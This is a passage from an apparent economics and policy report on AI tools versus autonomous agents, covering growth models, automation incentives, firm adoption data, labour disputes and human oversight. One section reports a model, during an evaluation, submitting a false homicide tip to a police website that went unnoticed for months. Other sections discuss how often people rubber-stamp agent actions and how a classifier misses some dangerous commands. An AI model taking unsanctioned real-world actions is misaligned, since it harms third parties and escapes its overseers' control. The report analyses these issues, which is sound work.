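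Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for 2025–2045, drawing the uncertain figures at random from wide ranges. Average growth was 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large.

A few explosive runs raise that average. Two economies that grew at exactly 2.0 and 5.8 percent for twenty years would end with a ratio of only 2.1. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 percent, the ratio would be about 1.7, which better represents a typical run. Tool World grew faster in about 2 percent of the runs.

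The difference depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing could support, then on how much the economy invested in computing and how good the agents were at research. Agents added little to growth where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but where they made up at least 90 percent, Agent World was growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045. No large economy has sustained growth close to that fast, and Sytsma calls the ranges for agents' abilities highly speculative.

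The result follows largely from how Sytsma defines the two worlds, as he acknowledges. In his equations, AI tools raise output only through research, so a program that let every clerk process twice as many invoices would not raise output directly. If he counted that program as doubling effective labour, it would raise output by 57 percent, the same as one agent per worker. Agents have the advantage because a firm can keep adding them without hiring anyone. The model also leaves out the intermediate case, in which one person directs many agents, as one operator might mind several lathes.

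Agent World needs a workplace with almost no exceptions. The seven-step office procedure in the previous section left a clerk with 13 percent of the cases. If each exception takes as long as an ordinary case used to, the clerk can support at most 7.7 times as many cases as before (1/0.13). If it takes twice as long, the limit is 3.8 times. Output would then depend on the number of clerks again, however many agents the firm ran. Sytsma excludes this limit by treating people and agents as perfect substitutes. He also assumes that the agents are safe and that displaced workers move smoothly into other roles.

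Even if his figures were right, they would measure a gain to the whole economy. A firm deciding whether to buy an agent compares its own costs, and automation can lower those costs even when the economy as a whole loses.

### When replacing a worker pays the firm but not society

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) explains how this can happen. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's wish to retain and motivate staff. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Firms have most to gain by automating these jobs, since the saving includes the rent.

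Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $22 in the next-best job, where their output would also be worth $22. A machine can do the present job equally well and costs $25 an hour. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, and the worker loses $8 an hour by changing jobs. Society is $3 an hour poorer because it spends $25 on a machine to free labour worth $22.

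If the machine costs $20 instead of $25, the firm gains $10, the worker still loses $8, and society is $2 better off. A second firm that pays its workers $22 for the same job won't buy the $25 machine. Automation therefore tends to remove the better-paid version of a job first.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of workers exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as one would expect if the better-paid jobs were disappearing. The automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives, close to the gap in the example. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by an estimated 3 percent over the period, but the loss of these jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

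The theory requires that wages don't fully adjust. In the first example, the worker and the firm would both do better by agreeing on a wage of $24 than if the firm used the machine. Real employers and workers often can't make such a bargain because of a contract or what other employees are paid. GE did set lower pay grades for its lathe operators at Lynn, and then had high turnover and strikes.

A firm that automates to save rents may not want control for its own sake. In the Background's rule, the rent is already part of w, the wages saved, so the purchase is profitable with m at zero. A firm that valued control for its own sake would buy the machine even at $32 an hour, giving up $2 to remove the worker's bargaining power. The two motives can still produce similar evidence, since unions often raise pay. For example, AT&T converted unionised cities somewhat faster, which could reflect either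 motive.

The study covers older forms of automation and does not compare tools with agents. Its logic suggests that competition somewhat favours agents, because a firm saves a well-paid employee's whole wage by replacing them with an agent but none of it by giving them a tool. But a firm could also capture the rent with a tool that lets a cheaper worker do the job, much as Babbage would have advised. Competition can therefore favour replacing expensive people even where autonomy works no better than a tool.

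### The case for restraint

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face made a broader case against autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. They oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people, but accept that less autonomous agents can be useful. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

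Human judgment was valuable in this example because a mistake could have caused enormous loss, and the people involved had independent information and enough time to use it. The operators at Milford Haven also had the authority to intervene, but they faced an alarm every two and a half seconds. The example therefore supports keeping a person in charge of a dangerous decision if that person can check it, but it has little bearing on agents that do low-risk work such as sorting invoices.

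*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objected to autonomy as a goal for AI research. It argued that developers who try to replicate people optimise for artificial measures when they could be helping people work together, and that the results concentrate power in an engineering elite. MIT's numerical-control project is a fair precedent. Its engineers undervalued machinists' skill, and Kelley later found that plants did better when production workers wrote more of the programs. But dial telephones also replaced people outright, and most callers did not need an operator's help.

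Using his model, Sytsma roughly estimates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be worthwhile if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who puts less weight on the model's few explosive runs. Someone who counted a catastrophe as a loss of fifty years' GDP would consider restraint worthwhile if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Sytsma thinks this is a fairly low bar where the danger is human extinction. The calculation doesn't show whether restraint would reduce the danger by that much, and a single firm has little reason to make it, because most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

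### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may transform society but expect the pace to depend more on people and organisations than on the systems' capabilities. They attribute to many AI chief executives the opposing view that a superintelligent AI would overcome the obstacles people and organisations present. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

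AT&T's slow conversion to dial telephones fits this well, but the company did eventually replace its local operators. Slow organisations can explain why autonomy arrives late, but they give no reason to expect that firms will prefer tools permanently. Kapoor and colleagues published their piece to announce a research organisation that will study these bottlenecks, so it mostly argues for a position rather than testing it.

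AI agents may also need less preparation than automatic exchanges did. AT&T had to change telephones, numbers and directories before callers could dial, while an agent can often use the same screens and email as the employee it replaces. But the firm must still decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes and who takes over the cases it can't finish, much as AT&T had to find new ways to help confused callers.

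## AI deployment, 2023–2026: which motives show in what firms buy and build

A Census Bureau survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026 found that 24.6 percent of American businesses used AI, up from 17.3 percent the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the latest six surveys and found a higher rate, 40.7 percent, among businesses with at least 250 employees.

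Other counts are higher because they measure different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites 55.9 percent for September 2026, but this covers only American businesses whose payments the finance company Ramp can see. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69 percent of their firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

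AI has spread faster across firms than within them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census Bureau data for late 2025 and early 2026, found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that among firms with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026. Over the same period, the average number of AI technologies used by each firm with AI rose from 1.4 to 1.6 (The Next Web, 2026).

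In these headline figures, a firm that summarises meetings with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agents write and test its software. The companies that sell AI have more detailed records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index based on samples of its users' sessions. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reported that most use a year earlier had been conversation, and that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carried out by itself.

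For that edition, a program rated how much Claude decided for itself in each session, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, an agent used mainly for programming, scored on average 0.37 points higher than those in the other products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kinds of task. To write a blog post, the typical user of the other products went through 13 rounds of discussion with Claude, while the typical Claude Code user gave one instruction. The gap probably understates the difference between agents and chatbots, because the other products included Cowork, where Claude can also work alone for hours.

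These records show that many people use agents regularly, but not what share of firms do. Anthropic is among the heaviest users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

### Why "automation" does not mean "agent"

Anthropic also classifies a session as automation if the user asks for a result and contributes little else, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on the task together. Readers often take automation to mean agents and augmentation to mean tools.

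Anthropic's categories describe how much the person contributes, whereas the choice between a tool and an agent depends on what the system may decide and do. Someone who types "translate this document" and leaves with the translation has automated the task by Anthropic's definition, but a program that translates on request and then stops is a bounded tool. Translations are also among the outputs for which Anthropic found the least AI autonomy, because the original text largely determines the answer. A session in which an engineer spends an afternoon redirecting an agent as it edits and tests a program would count as augmented.

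In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* classed an often-quoted 77 percent of business use through its API as automated, compared with about half of use on its website. An API lets a company's software send requests to the model. Anthropic has pointed out that because nobody is typing, most of these requests look automated whatever the model does with them. For example, a shop's software might send Claude each customer's email and get back one of five labels. That would count as automation, though the model has only done one small task.

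Anthropic reported that augmented use on the website rose five points to 52 percent in November 2025, while automated use fell to 45 percent. By February 2026, augmentation had increased slightly on both the website and the API (Anthropic, 2026). Agents were becoming more common over the same period, so the shift toward augmentation did not mean that firms were retreating from agents.

### The cost of checking and repairing the work

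Firms mostly give economic reasons for using AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent directly benefited employees, according to a summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Anthropic chose the companies for variety from among its own customers, so the percentages may not hold for other firms.

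Whether an agent saves money depends on how often it finishes the job and what it costs to check whether it did. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

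Suppose, with invented costs, that a professional takes ten hours over a project at $50 an hour, or $500. An agent attempts it for $20, and the professional checks the result. If the work isn't good enough, the professional throws it away and does the project by hand. When the agent succeeds on a fraction a of projects and a check costs r dollars, the average cost is

20 + r + (1 − a) × 500

This is less than $500 only if r is below 500a − 20.

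At the 2025 success rate, 500a is $12.50, which is less than the agent's fee, so the firm would lose money even if checking were free. With an agent that succeeds 21 percent of the time, the firm can spend up to $85 on checking, enough for an hour and 42 minutes. With Fable 5.2 it can spend up to $186.50, enough for about three hours and 44 minutes. If the check takes two hours, the firm saves about $87 a project with Fable 5.2 and loses $15 with an agent that succeeds 21 percent of the time. If the check takes four hours, the firm loses money with Fable 5.2 too.

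A professional can often repair a bad result instead of starting again. If repairs take five hours on average, Fable 5.2 saves $133 a project even with the four-hour check. The index doesn't measure checking or repair time, so nobody can tell from the success rate alone whether a firm should use the agent.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. A report graded 82 percent may need half an hour of editing, or a day of checking to find the errors. The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a firm can't safely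 save money by having a model check its own work.

People who use agents every day seem to understand this calculation. In interviews with 53 Anthropic engineers and researchers, republished by OwnYourAI, staff said they often delegated work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. Users also stay more involved when the work is valuable. Anthropic matched sessions to occupations and found that sessions in the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those in the worst-paid third. This is compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that firms automate well-paid jobs first, because here users decided how much to delegate.

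The person who saves time with an agent isn't always the one who has to check its work. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an employee at one of the 58 companies sent the IT team seven pages of instructions written by Claude. Huxiu reports that such messages could take the sender seconds to produce and colleagues more than ten minutes to understand. If six colleagues each lose ten minutes, the firm loses an hour of work that no record attributes to AI.

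Anthropic's staff have reached the limit of what they can check. Wilmers and colleagues found that even employees outside technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. Sessions would finish five times as fast without the waiting, which resembles Gwern's argument for removing people. But an agent uses little computing while it waits, so the wait is a serious expense only if the work is urgent. GE had a much stronger reason to hurry the operator, because its numerically controlled lathes at Lynn cost money every hour whether they were cutting or not.

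Some firms have changed jobs to suit this limit. According to Faisal, the most valuable uses in the interviews involved reorganising work, for instance by putting one person in charge of a whole process or moving staff to work that AI could not do, such as reviewing code and making strategic decisions. The first change resembles what the bank did with its upstairs clerks when it introduced cheque imaging. Firms that broaden jobs in this way probably did not buy AI mainly to take decisions away from staff.

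### AI that measures people or gives them orders

The clearest examples of the managerial motive in Anthropic's interviews are cases where AI measured employees' work. One operations supervisor started each day with an AI report on the output and error rate of each member of his 12-person document team. If someone fell behind, he could ask, "Okay, what happened this hour?" (Heil, 2026, *Can My Boss See This?*). At another company, an AI agent scored customer-service conversations on dozens of points and sent the scores to a dashboard for managers.

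Managers who buy a system to measure work can be expected to use its measurements. The supervisor plainly used them. The customer-service managers did not take their scores seriously, and a two-year-old model was still producing them. That firm may have wanted better control and been disappointed, or the scores may have taken so little effort to produce that nobody bothered to turn them off. Two anecdotes can't show how common either case is, but they show that AI has made detailed supervision practical in work that was once hard to measure. The Internal Revenue Service could time its employees' calls in the 1980s, but a person had to listen to judge whether a call had gone well.

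The supervisor's report is a bounded tool, since it summarises the figures and leaves the next step to him. It did not automate any of the 12 employees' work, but it may still leave them less free to vary their pace. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on skills at work in Denmark* (2022), Jacob Holm and Edward Lorenz found that AI reduced employees' autonomy when it gave them orders. A program that only tells a warehouse worker which shelf to go to next can leave the worker almost nothing to decide. A firm that buys tools rather than agents can therefore still take control from its staff if managers are the ones using the tools.

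Holm and Lorenz's data predate ChatGPT, and the employers who bought order-giving systems may have been those who already preferred close control. If so, workers lost autonomy partly because of that preference and not only because of the AI. Current systems could extend such control to office work. According to Heil, an engineering executive told Anthropic that people now want to "make your work legible to the agents your manager uses". Employees who write for such an agent may learn to satisfy whatever it measures, as GE's operators did when they ran slow cycles to raise their tape time.

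### Is there evidence of labour control?

There is little direct evidence that employers choose AI to weaken workers' bargaining power, though they may have a reason to. According to Huxiu, one executive told Anthropic's interviewers that employees would not reveal how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend their ten spare hours a week walking the dog. TRW's machinists had similarly kept some control over their pace by setting every feed dial to 80 percent. If the company ran the AI agent itself, it would get those ten hours. But the story only shows why an employer might want such an agent, and the employer might also want the ten hours simply because they are worth money.

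Unions have fought over automation in several recent contracts. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation. The contract that followed runs until 2030 and keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human involvement. It lets employers introduce other technology on terms that protect jobs. The dockworkers secured operator-controlled automation by bargaining. Their wages are high enough that employers could prefer automatic cranes for the savings alone, without also wanting to weaken the union.

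Hollywood's screenwriters won detailed terms on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under their agreement, a studio can't require a writer to use AI software, but a writer may use it if the studio consents. AI can't receive credit as a writer, and a studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one, so a studio could have had AI produce a poor first draft and paid a writer only to fix it. The agreement prevents this because AI output doesn't count as source material. Also in 2023, the actors' union won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas of performers.

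According to the writers' union, the studios rejected its AI proposal before the strike and offered annual meetings about technology instead. They evidently wanted to remain free to decide later how to use AI. A studio could want to buy a cheap draft and a cheap rewrite, which would be the Babbage principle again, purely to save money. These disputes are better evidence of what unions can achieve than of what employers intended. Like the machinists' locals in 1969, the dockworkers and writers could get good terms because employers found it hard to do without them.

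Call centres have fewer such advantages, but one Australian case had the same outcome. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and team leaders had to answer them. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant. A bank that valued control enough to pay for it might have kept the cuts. But the union had taken the dispute to an industrial tribunal, and that pressure may have contributed as much to the reversal as the cost of unanswered calls.

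Job losses can't supply the missing evidence of motive, because a firm that needs fewer people will employ fewer whatever its motive was. Two thirds of the companies Anthropic interviewed had reduced hiring because of AI, but only two companies had abolished jobs and dismissed the people in them, Huxiu reports. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 percent of technical hires to 9 percent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. New graduates rarely have much bargaining power, so an employer trying to weaken its workers would be unlikely to start with them. Researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the figures shortly before an expected share listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

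By early 2026, few businesses in the wider economy reported that AI had changed their employment, so there was little for any motive to explain. The Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 percent said it had made no difference, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it.

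Firms' stated reasons are also limited evidence of their motives. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' stated reasons for using AI with later outcomes in their industries and found that the two did not consistently match. Firms may have been honest about their reasons but wrong about what AI would do. A better test of labour control as a motive would follow Feigenbaum and Gross's work on telephone operators and compare otherwise similar firms with and without unions, to see which chose agents and which chose tools.

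### What workers want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers which parts of their jobs they wanted AI agents to take over. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on computers. Workers first talked aloud about their jobs, then rated only tasks they knew. They rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what current systems could do.

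Workers gave 46.1 percent of the tasks an average score above 3, even after the survey had prompted them to think about job security and how much they enjoyed the work. Only 7 percent of tasks scored 4 or more, and 6 percent scored 2 or less. When workers favoured automation, their most common reason, given in 69 percent of responses, was to free time for more valuable work.

Shao and colleagues asked how much people and AI should work together on each task. Their scale runs from H1, where the AI does everything, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. In 45.2 percent of occupations, the level workers most often wanted was H3, an equal partnership. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Self-interest may explain some of that difference, but the experts knew the software better than the jobs, and the history of numerical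 control gives some reason to trust workers' judgment about what their work needs.

When asked how they imagined using AI, 28 percent of the workers expressed some fear or other negative feeling. Of these, 45 percent didn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable (about one in eight of all the workers), and 23 percent feared losing their job (about one in sixteen). The question did not mention either subject, so more workers may have been worried than said so. The survey dates from early 2025, when agents were far weaker, and its volunteers came from LinkedIn and two online job platforms.

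In a newer survey, Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions in May and June 2026. Those with the most automated sessions were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy. But they had mostly chosen what to hand over, and could take a task back if the result was poor. An employee whose manager replaces part of their job with an agent has no such choice, and might feel differently about the same software. The sample was also unusual, since about 30 percent of respondents had computing jobs and only 12 percent were women.

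When asked about their hopes for the economy in ten years, over half of the users wanted to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many probably wanted both, which is roughly the division of labour that Fikes and Henderson proposed for office clerks in 1980.

### The sellers' interest in agents

The Air Force created the early market for numerical control by choosing the method and paying for the machines. AI has no buyer in quite that position, but investors and developers have funded agents ahead of demand from ordinary firms. Some have also appealed to employers' impatience with staff. In 2024 Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI sales agents, put up billboards reading "Stop Hiring Humans" and promised on one that its agents wouldn't complain about work-life balance. Like the 1982 advertisement for a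 "Management-Run" grinder, the billboards show what a seller thought would get attention, but they are much weaker evidence of why anyone bought the product.

To see where investors' money goes, Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks in their survey. In 41.0 percent of the matches, workers had little desire to automate the task. The researchers call this a mismatch, but it may be smaller than it sounds, because workers scored their desire for automation at 3 or less on 53.9 percent of all tasks. If the researchers used the same cutoff for low desire, start-ups chose such tasks somewhat less often than they would have at random. The figure suggests that investors pay limited attention to workers' wishes, but it is not evidence that they set out to defy them.

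Developers can earn more from agents than from tools. They charge API customers by the token, a small unit of text, and Anthropic found that the kinds of output for which users delegated most also used the most tokens. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the typical session. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee are an exception, because their heavy use costs the developer money. Developers also influence how much people delegate by how they design their products. Among sessions that used the same model, Sonnet, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy. Some of that gap must come from the users, since people who want to delegate will choose the product built for it.

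Firms mostly buy AI with their own money, so their choices are better evidence of what they want than the aircraft companies' government-funded purchases were. The exception is any agent that a developer sells below cost, using investors' money to cover the loss. If firms keep such an agent after the price rises, they must find it worth the full cost, whichever of the three motives they have.

The Air Force also shaped the product to its own needs, which left small shops with little they could afford. AI developers know software best, and their own programmers are among the heaviest users of agents. Computing jobs account for roughly 30 percent of Claude's use but 4 percent of American employment. Shao and colleagues found that start-up investment was concentrated in software development and business analysis. A programmer can often check an agent's work by running tests that take seconds,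 but most offices have nothing comparable. According to Huxiu, the operations director of a large law firm planned to have AI build a recruitment dashboard but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

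## Human oversight of AI agents: what the industrial cases imply and where the comparison fails

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions that AI agents took through Anthropic's API around the start of 2026. That person could be an engineer who plans every step or a clerk who repeatedly clicks "approve". The cases from machine shops, refineries and offices suggest asking whether the person can stop the system, whether they have the knowledge and time to judge it, what they lose by overriding it, and who pays to keep up their skill.

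Debates over autonomous weapons have produced a similar standard, "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), it requires that people understand how a system reaches its decisions, have enough time to act, and can intervene effectively. In the industrial cases, operators who had an override did not always use it, so control also depends on the drawbacks of intervening and on whether operators maintain their skills.

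### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, classifies agents by what they leave to the user. In its example, a user asks for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model and software tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can change |
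|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises articles on request and completes lines of code. | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads and summarises while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. | The plan and the agent's text. The user can take over any task. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further. | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over. |
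| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and format. It contacts the user only when it needs a password, say, or a yes to the format. | The user can refuse what the agent asks to do. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and finds its own way past obstacles. | The user can read a log and switch the agent off. |

The essay concludes that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. OTA reached much the same view of computer-controlled machine tools in 1984. A level 5 user is like the lathe operator whose only override is an emergency stop. The essay recommends level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. It suggests that the risks of level 5 probably outweigh its benefits in most cases.

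These levels describe how the designer intended the agent to be used, which may differ from how the user actually uses it. An approver who agrees to everything turns a level 4 agent into something close to level 5. The essay lists this "rubber stamping" among the problems designers have yet to solve.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

Users can stop the agent at all five levels, but they have to know when. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form on that page, indicating that it might have information about a case.

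The police learned of the false tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out.

Sending a form takes seconds and can't be undone. A stop button would have helped only someone who was watching at that moment and understood what the model was about to do. The police site's own screening kept the tip from reaching detectives.

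Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including this one. Anthropic judged that they had minimal effect on the outside world, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension resembles Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically where stopping causes little loss. Because the tip came from a test, it can't show how often agents do such things at work. But Anthropic built and ran the model, and still took months to notice the tip.

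### Approving without looking

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command before running it. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment, without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected of people watching for a rare fault.

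Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a second program to check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the product and gains when people let it run for longer. The testers also had less reason to be careful than they would with their own employer's code. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but points out that auto mode still lets 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems. It made auto mode the default for new Claude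 Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its other apps.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A plan is short enough to think about and easy to change. Some users who reject a plan may only prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one. But it suggests that designers waste people's attention by asking them to approve every command.

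Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. New users interrupted 5 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic infers that experienced people stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead.

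That is plausible, but users supplied missing information or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

On Anthropic's API, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67 percent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, and Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A firm may therefore supervise agents least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to find afterwards.

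### The price of pressing stop

The person who stops a machine may be blamed for it, while somebody else gets the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting an agent wastes $200 of work, and that a fault would do $10,000 of damage if the agent continued. The firm gains from a halt whenever the chance of a fault is above 2 percent. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 halts will be unnecessary. An employee whose manager complains about each unnecessary halt will soon wait for much stronger signs of trouble. At Yokkaichi, operators who had a stop button still phoned for permission to use it.

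Programmers who direct their own agents can easily interrupt, type a correction and let the agent continue, which may be why experienced users do it so often. But caution can make them look less productive if managers count output. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Keener programmers may have switched to auto mode first, but a manager who attributes the whole difference to auto mode will think that someone who still reviews every command gets about 20 percent less done. That employee can't easily justify the time spent on review, since nobody records the accidents that review prevents.

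Designers partly decide how much an intervention disrupts the work. The Bendix feed dial let a machinist slow a cut without ending it. Similarly, a level 3 user can pause the agent, change one step and let it continue. A level 5 user, the observer, can only shut everything down, and has only a log for judging when to do so.

### How skill fades

Evidence is growing that people lose skill when AI does their work, though it covers only a few kinds of work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before they began routinely using AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The study compares two periods, so something else may also have changed between them.

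Singh and colleagues also cite research on learners. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library gained little speed on average and became worse at reading and debugging code unaided. School students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access to it they scored below classmates who had never used it.

The design of the assistance seems to matter a good deal. In *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 60 people practised racing and parallel parking in a driving simulator. The program estimated how much help would improve a learner's driving from each position. It steered the learner towards positions where help made a large difference, then gave less of it there. The learners' unaided driving improved by up to seven times as much as with ordinary shared steering, and they had half as many collisions as people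 who practised alone. This is promising for training, but the participants were acquiring a skill, and a veteran who is losing one may need something different.

### Why a firm may let it fade

Singh and colleagues built a mathematical model of the employer's choice. An AI system completes a share α of tasks correctly when it works, and fails with probability π. When it fails, a worker takes over and completes a share s, which is lower than α. The firm chooses how involved to keep the worker while the AI is working, from h = 0 (not at all) to h = 1 (fully). Involvement lowers output today, because the worker is less accurate than the AI, but it changes the worker's skill in the next period:

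s₂ = s₁ + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ](α − s₁)

Here γ is the rate at which unused skill fades, and φ is the rate at which an involved worker learns. Learning also depends on π, because workers get unaided practice only when the AI fails.

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 tasks right and a worker alone gets 60 right. Suppose also that γ is 0.3, φ is 0.5, and full involvement lowers the AI's score from 90 to 88.5. These figures are all invented, and the calculation leaves out any change in wages.

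If the AI fails 30 percent of the time, the firm completes about 1.1 fewer tasks per 100 now if it involves the worker (0.7 × 1.5). In the next period, the worker would score 63.2 if involved now and 53.7 if not. The firm needs that extra skill 30 percent of the time, so it gains about 2.8 tasks per 100 in that period. Because this gain is larger than the current loss, the firm keeps the worker involved.

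If the AI fails only 5 percent of the time, involving the worker reduces output by 1.4 tasks per 100 and keeps the worker's score at 60.7 instead of 51.5. Because the firm seldom needs the worker, the higher score gains it less than half a task, so it lets the skill fade. Skill is also harder to maintain when the AI is more reliable. To keep the worker's score at 60, the firm must set h at 0.92 with the reliable AI, compared with 0.67 with the unreliable one.

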